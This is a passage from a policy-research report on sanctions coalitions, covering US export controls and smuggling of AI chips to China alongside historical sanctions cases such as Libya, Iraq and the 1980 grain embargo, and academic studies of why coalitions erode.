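| July 2025 | Agreement to license the H20 | Looser |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of Nvidia's more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and limits on renting computing power to Chinese firms | Tighter |

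The United States can apply these rules to foreign companies without their governments' agreement, because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The October 2023 expansion of the rules required foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, to get an American licence to supply certain blacklisted Chinese designers, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

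The Netherlands and Japan have required licences under their own laws for some exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023. Their firms could lose substantial sales. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, expected about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are harder to classify because they want American chips but also do business with China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but used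 only 1 percent of the chips. Wong said most of the chips go straight to buyers elsewhere without entering Singapore, so the difference alone is not evidence of smuggling.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister told operators to comply with the new American rule while his government sought clarification. The United States had loosened its controls on chip sales to the UAE by July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

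The November rule gives transit states a reason to help with enforcement. American officials reviewing a licence for one of the five named countries will consider how well that country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The Security Council never offered Pakistan a similar incentive to police supply routes to the Taliban.

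### Estimates of smuggling

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips have risen steeply. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, and plausibly a few thousand. CNAS (2023) expected larger operations to follow. Its next estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each probably handled.

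*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates how many AI chips were diverted up to the end of 2025. It combines two methods and gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which allows different chip models to be counted in the same unit.

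1. The researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total for claims that might be false and increased it for smuggling that nobody had found, assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter. This gave a median of about 530,000.
2. They also followed CNAS in multiplying sellers by sales. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000.

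The detection rate is the weakest part of the first method, because the researchers based it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000. One is a set of American charges over servers made by Supermicro. The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. Nobody has shown that the rest went to China, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none did.

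The two methods are a weaker check on each other than they appear, because both may include some of the same chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar figure, 452,000 H100-equivalents, but this adds little support because its analyst started from CNAS's estimate for 2024.

Customs records provide evidence independent of dealers and prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate, from one country. Two countries' customs records can also differ for innocent reasons, such as recording goods by where they were made instead of where they last stopped.

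Epoch's figures suggest that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer models. The American ban on the H20 in April 2025 gave Chinese buyers a new reason to use the black market, so this growth does not show that governments became less strict.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The main cases of those two years involve very different amounts.

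| Charges announced | Accused | Alleged quantity or value |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, United States | Four people using a front company | At least 50 H200s, several batches of H100s and ten supercomputers |
| March 2026, United States | A senior vice president of Supermicro and two associates | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million of them diverted to China |
| August 2026, Taiwan | Nine people, including an Nvidia manager | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips |
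| October 2026, United States | The owner of Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers |

Most of these are untested allegations. The Supermicro executive, a co-founder of the company, pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The larger sums also do not all represent chips that reached China. In the Supermicro case, WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports $2.5 billion of orders, of which prosecutors specifically say $510 million went to China, though Epoch quotes the indictment as claiming that "most" of the servers went there. One much smaller case on Epoch's list, involving 1,776 chips, rests on a plea deal.

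Prosecutors have generally acted long after the chips moved. The Earthmade shipments allegedly began in 2023, when American chips could be exported to Singapore and Malaysia without a licence, and the arrest came three years later. Prosecuting a smuggler can deter others but leaves the chips with the buyer.

Taiwan's chip-smuggling case matters because many of Nvidia's chips and servers come from there. Taiwan brought the charges in its own courts, the kind of voluntary help an ad hoc coalition relies on. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls the case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

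The prosecutions have not stopped the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

### Rented computing as a coverage gap

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time on them in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia. Epoch wrote in April 2026 that American rules generally permitted this, subject to limits on certain uses and customers. In the same month, the chairmen of two congressional committees listed remote access alongside smuggling among the ways China was working to "cheat and steal" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

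A Chinese firm could usually rent chips from a Malaysian owner, but it could not lawfully buy the same chips for its own Malaysian data centre without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, confirmed in May that exporters needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that this applied even if the company took delivery in Singapore, Malaysia or the UAE.

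This gap probably gave China more computing power than smuggling did. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of that comes from Chinese-made chips and capacity rented abroad, with less from smuggled chips and legal imports. Epoch found that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power, but its total excludes rented capacity.

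Renting chips gives users less secure access than buying smuggled servers, though, because a data-centre owner can disconnect a customer the day the rules change.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of the gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, added up across linked data centres. One H100 has just under 16,000 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

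BIS also made claims, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, about the legality of earlier rentals. Some rentals that seemed to fall outside the controls may therefore have breached them.

Other routes remain, including rentals below the threshold. Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have obtained Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States is not normally an export, so border controls cannot stop these companies from obtaining the chips.

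### The United States relaxes its own controls

On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China. President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell China the H200, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). This share would give the government a financial interest in the exports it is supposed to restrict.

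The rule followed in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now review licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register included limiting shipments of a product to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requiring buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

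BIS approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies from December to May, out of 3.4 million that suppliers had asked to sell, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. If all the approved chips were in the class of the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100, and had arrived, their combined computing power would have been about a third greater than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

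Few H200s reached China. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He had reason to reassure Congress, but other evidence supports him. Nvidia left sales to China out of its revenue forecast in February. The approved orders listed in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* were marked "not shipped", and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped supplying H200s to China.

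China may be partly responsible for the low numbers. After the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch. Chinese authorities also reportedly told technology companies to use domestic chips, Maruccia writes in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. If so, China's wish for self-sufficiency limited the effect of lifting the ban.

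The American government was itself divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher controls, and the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the November rule, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). Trump, who was due in China for a summit that week, defended Lutnick for trying not to damage relations. Within days Bessent said sales to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). China had an influence over the government leading the sanctions against it that the Taliban never had.

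### Chip tracking and other proposals

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. None of the bills was law yet. Support for them grew after a scandal in November over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former director of Megaspeed.

For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation above the H200. It would also restrict remote access.

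The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. The text that a House committee approved in March gives the department up to a year and lets it choose between methods, including periodic inspections and software that reports a chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections work only if they are random or at very short notice. She says she has no legal expertise, but the Supermicro case supports her point, because prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived auditors with fake equipment.

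Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but at the end of November it announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software for locating chips. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it does not show how well the software would resist tampering.

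*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) describes the Match Act as requiring US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would negotiate first and then apply American controls to foreign firms. An earlier draft would have barred ASML and others from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the version before Congress in December lets them do so with American permission. The bill might hold the coalition together by compelling allies to comply, but Dutch and Japanese firms could fairly object to giving up Chinese customers while Nvidia has licences to sell there.

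### Do the controls still slow China?

The main argument against the controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to restrict satellite exports, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

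That growth is real, but counting chips exaggerates it because Huawei's are less powerful than Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The controls are only one cause of the growth. The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and China would have wanted its own chips anyway. Huawei has also relied on foreign factories. The House Select Committee on China, which favours the controls, says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to what China can make without such help.

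Supporters of the controls also cite the experience of Chinese companies. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns against chip sales to China, says that the leading Chinese AI developer DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek's chief executive called the export controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress. He may have exaggerated the shortage to win government help, but he had little to gain from admitting that American policy works.

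The licence applications are perhaps better evidence because they show what buyers wanted. Suppliers asked to send China 3.4 million chips in six months. If most were as powerful as the H200, their combined computing power would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of everything China owned or rented. The figure may be inflated, since buyers often over-order when they expect refusals, but even half of it would suggest a severe shortage.

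Black-market prices also suggest the controls raise buyers' costs. Epoch says smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though the markup in one case was under 30 percent. Nvidia says it does not support or repair diverted systems. Rich companies can pay these costs. Chinese developers have also learned to train capable models with less computing power, so a chip shortage does not delay their AI proportionally.

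The controls probably still limit how much computing power China as a whole can get, but they are much worse at keeping chips from a particular buyer. American prosecutors allege that one network moved $510 million of servers to China in about two months of 2025. The coalition against Iraq could set back a weapons programme by seizing a single load of missile gyroscopes, but Nvidia sells so many AI chips that smugglers can lose many shipments and still supply a customer who needs only a few thousand.

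## How long coalitions last and why members leave

The coalitions described so far held for very different lengths of time before a government openly broke with them.

| Case | Imposed | First breach on record | First open defiance | End or present state | Form of erosion | Years until defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | April 1992 | April 1996 | September 1997 (Arab League), June 1998 (OAU) | Suspended April 1999 | Collective defiance | 5.4 or 6.2 |
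| Taliban | November 1999, arms embargo January 2001 | February 2001, alleged | None | Overtaken by war in late 2001 | Tolerated evasion, beside wide coverage gaps | None in 2 years |
| Iraq | August 1990 | 1990, Jordan's oil purchases | August 2000, if the flights to Baghdad count | Overtaken by invasion in March 2003 | Tolerated evasion, then disputed flights | 10 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | December 2019 at the latest | None declared | In force, without a panel since 2024 | Tolerated evasion, loss of monitoring | None, but 17.4 to Russia's veto |
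| Iran | Restored September 2025 | Late 2025, alleged | September 2025 | In force, without a working committee | Refusal to recognise the sanctions | 0 |
| AI chips | October 2022 | 2023, estimated | None | In force, tightened again in November 2026 | Smuggling, relaxation by the primary sender | None, but 2.8 to the H20 decision |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. The Arab League's decision covered only certain flights to and from Libya, while the OAU threatened to drop the sanctions altogether. France and Russia said they were following the rules when they flew to Baghdad, so a strict count would show no open defiance over Iraq. No government could defy the chip controls in the legal sense, because no treaty obliged any of them to keep the controls.

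The cases are also a poor guide to how long a typical coalition lasts, because the list includes only coalitions that eroded. It would omit one whose members kept their word for a decade. Averaging the last column would make the estimate even less reliable, because the Taliban case ended before its outcome was clear. The Taliban lost power two years after the first sanctions took effect, so nobody knows whether Pakistan would eventually have defied the Council openly.

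Russia and China rejected the UN sanctions on Iran on the day the sanctions returned, so a binding UN resolution does not guarantee that erosion starts slowly. Evasion can also continue for a long time without leading to defiance. Russia buys North Korean shells but still has not renounced the sanctions it voted for.

### What tempts a member to leave

Sanctions remove sellers from the target's market, so the remaining sellers can charge more. In a textbook model where two identical countries supply a market and compete by choosing how much to sell, one country's profit rises to 2.25 times its previous level when the other stops selling. The reward for leaving a coalition is therefore largest when everyone else complies. A government that polices its own firms strictly also makes cheating more profitable for firms elsewhere.

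A member also gets less for its sacrifice as others leave. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, builds on the political scientist Lisa Martin's observation that each state gains more from taking part when more states do. A broad coalition can thus form quickly even if each member's support is weak, and it can collapse in the same way. When one government changes its mind and leaves, the rest gain less from staying, and the next most reluctant member may follow.

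Domestic pressure against sanctions tends to grow over time. Exporters who lost the target's market object from the start, and their argument grows stronger each year the target refuses to yield. They can find allies among other exporters who dislike trade restrictions and among people who dislike working closely with the primary sender. Smuggling adds to the pressure because it moves business beyond the government's control, which makes legalising the trade look attractive. Turkey's 2000 oil agreement with Iraq, which formalised purchases Turkish firms were already making, fits this pattern.

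The American grain embargo of 1980 combined all of these pressures. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to it. Eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, the other main exporters, promised to limit their sales and not to exploit the embargo. None of them supported the invasion. Argentina was the most reluctant, but Drezner thinks it went along because it believed the others wanted to impose sanctions.

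Within days of the US grain embargo, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price for grain. The Argentine agriculture minister said his country would not take part in the embargo, and in April Argentina signed a deal guaranteeing the Soviet Union grain for five years. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million metric tons of grain in 1980. President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office in 1981.

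The U.S. grain embargo against the Soviet Union is the clearest example in the literature of a cascade of defections, though it does not prove that Argentina brought the embargo down. Reagan had promised during his campaign to end it, and he might have done so even if every other exporter had kept to it. The case does show how cheaply a target can buy a defection, since the Soviet Union paid a premium to one supplier and the others resumed sales without being offered the same.

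### A coalition of ten states

An invented example shows why one exit sometimes destroys a coalition and sometimes changes little. Suppose ten states apply sanctions. Each state's benefit from taking part is 10 times the share of the other nine that still comply, and a state stays as long as its benefit at least equals its cost. The ten costs are 9.5, 8.5, 7.5, 6.5, 5.5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. While every state complies, each one's benefit is 10, so all stay.

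Now suppose that the target offers the last state a lucrative contract, and its cost of complying jumps from 0.5 to 14.

| State's cost | Other states still complying | Benefit of staying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 10.0 | Leaves |
| 9.5 | 8 | 8.9 | Leaves |
| 8.5 | 7 | 7.8 | Leaves |
| 7.5 | 6 | 6.7 | Leaves |
| 6.5 | 5 | 5.6 | Leaves |
| 5.5 | 4 | 4.4 | Leaves |
| 4 | 3 | 3.3 | Leaves |
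| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | Leaves |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | Leaves |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | Leaves |

Nine states leave although their own costs have not changed. If membership of an institution adds 3 to each state's benefit, the departures stop after the first row. The state with the contract still leaves, because its benefit of 13 is less than its cost of 14. The next state's benefit is now 11.9 against a cost of 9.5, so it stays, and so do the others.

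Much less than 3 would be enough. Once the first state has left, paying about 0.6 to the state with a cost of 9.5 alone would cover its shortfall and hold the remaining nine together, whereas keeping the defector would take 4. A primary sender with limited money might do better to reassure the next most reluctant member than to outbid the target for the one already leaving.

An institution can also weaken a coalition. Suppose that, with the original costs and no contract on offer, a regional organisation urges its members to stop complying. This lowers each state's benefit from staying by 3, to 7. The three states with the highest costs leave, the next three follow, and then the rest.

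The example simplifies by giving every state equal weight and assuming that governments respond only to the current number of members. The result also depends on how the costs are spaced. If the second state's cost had been 8.5 instead of 9.5, the cascade would not have started. Outsiders rarely know these costs, so it is hard for them to tell a stable coalition from one that would collapse if a single member left.

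### Drezner's test

Drezner set out to explain why at least four earlier studies had found that the most successful sanctions were those with the least cooperation among senders. His main test includes 110 cases from a dataset compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott that covers 1914 to 1990. The primary sender got no cooperation in 61 of these cases and significant cooperation in only ten. An international organisation had called for or enforced the sanctions in 24.

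The evidence gave little support to two possible explanations. The first was that senders seek partners mainly for disputes that the target cares about most, but cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes, nor reliably more common in disputes between hostile countries. The second was that senders unite around a principle, such as sovereignty, and then cannot compromise. But sanctions that invoked sovereignty did not last longer, and they attracted only slightly more support from international organisations.

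That left the possibility that coalitions form but do not hold. If so, cooperation should help when an organisation keeps the members in line and do harm when none does. Drezner tested this by using the level of cooperation, on a scale from one to four, to predict how much the target conceded, on a scale from zero to four. Without an organisation's support, cooperation had a coefficient of −0.594, significant at the 1 percent level. Support from an organisation added 0.915, significant at the 5 percent level, for a combined coefficient of 0.321. The pattern was the same when he predicted whether the target met the senders' demand, but the increase from an organisation's support narrowly missed significance.

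He concluded that an ad hoc coalition is worse than no coalition, because the target sees a chance to outlast it.

Drezner's figures support his warning about ad hoc coalitions better than his more hopeful claim about organised ones. An organisation's support has its own coefficient of −1.396, which is not statistically significant. With all the terms added, a broad ad hoc coalition scores 1.78 below a sender acting alone. A broad coalition backed by an organisation scores only 0.48 above a lone sender, and an organisation-backed coalition with minor cooperation scores slightly below. He does not test whether the 0.48 is distinguishable from zero.

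He also tried to find out whether smugglers or governments were to blame. The cost to the target rose from about 1 percent of its national output with no cooperation to 3.6 percent with significant cooperation, the highest level. At that level, the cost was 3.3 percent without an organisation and 3.7 percent with one. If smuggling had undermined ad hoc coalitions, adding members should not have raised the cost. He inferred that the problem was governments backsliding, or targets expecting them to.

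This is an inference by elimination. The data record how much cooperation senders promised at the start, but not who left or when. The grain embargo counts as a case of relatively high cooperation, even though it began to break down within days.

His figures on duration measure how long sanctions stayed in place, which is weak evidence of how long the partners applied them. The most common length for an episode was less than a year, the average was roughly five years, and 70 percent lasted less than five. Neither cooperation nor an organisation's support reliably predicted how long the sanctions lasted.

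The cases also end in 1990, before the UN sanctions on Libya and the Taliban. The Libya case matters here because one organisation helped its members break sanctions imposed by another. Drezner argues that organisations hold coalitions together by reassuring members that others will stay, giving leaders an answer to critics at home, and paying governments that waver. Leaving also harms the organisation, which members may value for other reasons. In 1998 the OAU offered African governments similar reassurance, and an answer to critics at home, for breaking the sanctions on Libya. These governments also belonged to the UN, so loyalty to one organisation conflicted with loyalty to the other.

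Drezner's data record only whether an organisation backed the primary sender, so they cannot capture cases where an organisation coordinates its members' exit from the coalition. His account of how organisations influence their members fits the Libyan case quite well, but his conclusion needs changing because organisations can strengthen whichever position their members adopt together, including defiance.

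### Later studies

Bapat and Morgan (2009) got a more favourable result for coalitions from a larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). They found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. According to Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic*, they had 888 cases, about six times as many as the older dataset.

The evidence also supported the theory that a coalition should do better than a single country when senders make only one demand. When they make several, the target can offer a deal that some members prefer to holding out, so the coalition needs an institution to keep it together. The Libyan case shows this danger, since the Council had made several demands and the OAU asked only for a neutral trial. But it also counts against the theory, because that coalition had UN backing. Walentek adds that the data contain few coalitions with several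 demands, so coding errors could account for their low success rate. In a later expansion of TIES to 1,412 cases, multilateral sanctions still did better overall.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because TIES includes threats. A target that gives in to a threat does so before any partner has had time to backslide, so these successes are little evidence of whether the coalition would have held. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, found clear differences between threatened and imposed sanctions. Across different statistical models, they found that the involvement of international institutions and severe costs to the target predicted success most consistently. Drezner's emphasis on institutions is therefore better supported than his claim that coalitions without them are worse than useless.

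Lifeline states can also defeat sanctions from outside the coalition. The political scientist Bryan Early studied nearly 100 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002 and summarised his research in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, an essay in the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound. Support from even one state that greatly increased its trade with the target made sanctions 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year and the United States 7 percent more likely to give up.

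When a target's foreign aid rose by about $230 million, sanctions were about 9 percent less likely to succeed that year and 41 percent more likely to end in failure. A similar fall made success 9 percent more likely. Early also found that close American allies were far more likely than other countries to become major trading partners of the target. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain all traded with Cuba despite the American embargo.

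These findings concern American sanctions, and many of the states that undermined them had never agreed to take part. Their trade was a gap in the sanctions' coverage, so it is better evidence about lifeline states than about erosion. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because traders may prefer targets that already look likely to hold out.

A model can also mislead if it assumes that alliances, trade dependence or democracy affect every third state in the same way. Some earlier findings change when analyses of trade from 1950 to 2006 allow the effect of each factor to depend on the others, and the results differ between the Cold War and the years after it. An average effect for "allies" may therefore be a poor predictor of what a particular ally will do.

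Walentek models why coalitions form. In his model, sanctioning costs a state $c$ and brings its partner a benefit $b$. Cooperation makes sense if $w \ge c/b$, where $w$ is the chance that the two will deal with each other again. If sanctioning costs 3 and the benefit is 5, that chance has to be at least 60 percent. The same condition applies to the chance that a state knows how its partner treated others in the past.

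He found that primary senders were more likely to lead multilateral sanctions if they had a record of sticking to sanctions or had long been members of the coordinating organisation. The membership result is less certain, because the effect seems to depend on the sender's record. The study also concerns forming a coalition, which is easier than keeping one together. Still, it gives partners a reason to watch how the primary sender behaves. When the United States relaxed its chip controls in 2025, it gave the Netherlands and Japan grounds to doubt that future restrictions would last.

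Governments also choose which sanctions to attempt, so imposed sanctions are not a random sample. Wei (2023) found in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions* that a primary sender was less willing to form a coalition when its foreign policy differed more from its potential partners'. In her model, a sender is also less likely to impose sanctions if it expects a third state to undermine them for geopolitical reasons. If she is right, many of the weakest potential coalitions never formed, and the success rates of imposed sanctions overstate what a government could expect in a case chosen at random.

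### Sanctions on paper and sanctions in practice

Most studies of duration measure how long a legal restriction lasts. Attia and Grauvogel (2021) built a dataset that treats each sender's sanctions as a separate case and records any expiry dates and conditions for lifting them. Their article, *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018*, counts 399 cases that were in place in 1990 or began later. Senders had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018. *Easier In Than Out*, a related paper, counts 292 cases since 1990 and gives the share lifted as around 85 percent. The older sanctions in the larger count may explain part of the difference.

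Vlasova, in *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that senders rarely lift sanctions. She points to the growing number in force in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, which lists 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022. That number can grow even if most sanctions eventually end, as long as governments impose new ones faster than old ones end. *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, a Chatham House paper by Sabatini and Isard (2025), uses the same database and counts 596 active sanctions at the end of 2023. The count leaves out one type of sanction on individuals, but it suggests that more than half of the cases had ended.

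*Easier In Than Out* also reports that fewer than half of sanctions end with the target at least partly complying. Targets can therefore benefit from waiting, though the figure does not separate senders who gave up from those whose sanctions expired.

None of these datasets can show how long the members of a UN coalition complied. Attia and Grauvogel's design would show that the EU had lifted its sanctions while the United States kept its own. But the UN counts as a single sender, so its members' actions are not recorded separately. The Libyan sanctions formally stayed in force for seven years, until the UN suspended them when Libya surrendered the suspects, so the defection by African states would not appear in the data.

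Sanctions can remain in force much longer than some members comply with them. The embargo on Iraq was in force for more than 12 years before the invasion, but Jordan never stopped buying Iraqi oil, and Turkey and Syria signed trade agreements with Iraq after about ten years. Most countries no longer host North Korean workers, but Russia and China still do. Neither coalition has a single duration, and measuring how long each member complied would require monthly trade records for each state.

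Restrictions can also persist in practice after the law is relaxed. The United States agreed in January 2026 to consider licences for exporting the H200 chip to China, but by July almost no H200s had arrived there. Counting the legal change as the end of the restriction would have been premature.

### What might hold a coalition together

Compensation is the most direct way to keep members who would otherwise leave because of the cost. *Brothers in arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2022) used a model of world trade to estimate that spreading losses evenly among the senders would have taken $591 million for the 2012 sanctions on Iran and $4.8 billion for the 2014 sanctions on Russia. The United States would have paid the most, about $3.13 billion across the two.

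A group of rich countries could afford those sums, and Article 50 of the UN Charter has never produced anything close to such transfers. But the simulation only evens out losses among existing coalition members and does not fully compensate any of them. It also leaves out political pressure, and a government's decision to stay may depend more on one angry industry than on national income. A fund would also attract false claims, since every member has a reason to say it is about to leave.

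Money also has to come with conditions. Drezner cites the payments to Jordan and Turkey as an example of how organisations keep wavering states compliant with sanctions on Iraq, yet both countries bought Iraqi oil outside UN control. Money also does not help where lost trade is not the motive, as with Namibia and Tanzania over Libya, or where it would not reach the people who profit, as in Pakistan.

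In the same simulations, acting together instead of separately raised the economic loss by 4.5 percent for Iran and 9.3 percent for Russia. Adding China to the coalition raised Iran's loss by 79 percent and Russia's by 22 percent. Money could therefore do far more good if spent on winning over one lifeline state than on keeping a dozen minor members, though this comparison leaves out what China would ask for in return.

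Secondary sanctions discourage countries from leaving a coalition by penalizing foreign companies that do business with the target. They work best on companies that need the American market or American banks more than they need the target. Drezner credits a 1996 law against foreign investors in Iranian energy with helping to keep foreign capital out of Iran, despite European and Japanese protests. Iran did not change its policies. Eric Lorber argued in a Cato Unbound exchange that since 2005 American financial power had made coalition building unnecessary, because other countries would choose the United States over Iran. Many banks and companies did make that choice, but China's purchases of Iranian oil in 2025 are strong evidence against the general claim.

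The threat is also hard to carry out. The primary sender has every reason to promise punishment before a partner defects, but punishing it afterwards means quarrelling with a country whose help the sender still needs. The United States waived its penalties on Jordan and Turkey every year for similar reasons. Wei suggests that such waivers may signal that a sender is unwilling to enforce its sanctions. Sabatini and Isard advise using secondary sanctions with caution, partly because investors from Russia, China and Iran have bought assets that Western firms had to avoid. Secondary sanctions seem more useful for deterring private firms than for keeping a reluctant government loyal.

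**Monitoring** is needed to know who is complying, but it does not stop trade by itself. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Yugoslavia in May 1992 and admitted six months later that it was not working. It then added customs inspectors in Macedonia, a maritime exclusion zone and a freeze on Serbian assets. Drezner cites a report that more than a thousand lorries still passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. He thinks the extra measures tightened the sanctions, though oil and other strategic goods kept arriving.

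Monitors can reassure honest members that others are complying, but they can also prove that others are cheating, which in the ten-state example would hasten the collapse. Monitoring therefore helps most when somebody is ready to act on the findings. For years, panels named firms, routes and even presidents, with few consequences for them. Having no monitors is still worse for the senders, because if members cannot check rumours of defection, the coalition may collapse over a false one.

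**Exemptions** make it easier for members to stay in a coalition by leaving some trade unsanctioned. When the United States and its allies sanctioned Russia in 2022, Wei notes, they initially spared diamonds imported by Belgium, uranium imported by France and luxury goods exported by Italy. Germany at first rejected an oil embargo but dropped its opposition a month later. Starting with narrower sanctions may have made it possible to agree on broader ones later, although the war was also changing opinion.

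An exemption is worth granting if it removes a large grievance and frees only a small share of the trade that matters to the sanctions' aim. Exempting pilgrimage flights to Mecca met that test. Exempting civilian goods for Iraq also met it if the aim was to stop weapons, but much less so if the aim was to make Iraq comply. Governments can stretch an exemption, as they did when planes carrying oil executives landed in Baghdad as humanitarian flights. Each exemption also encourages other members to ask for their own.

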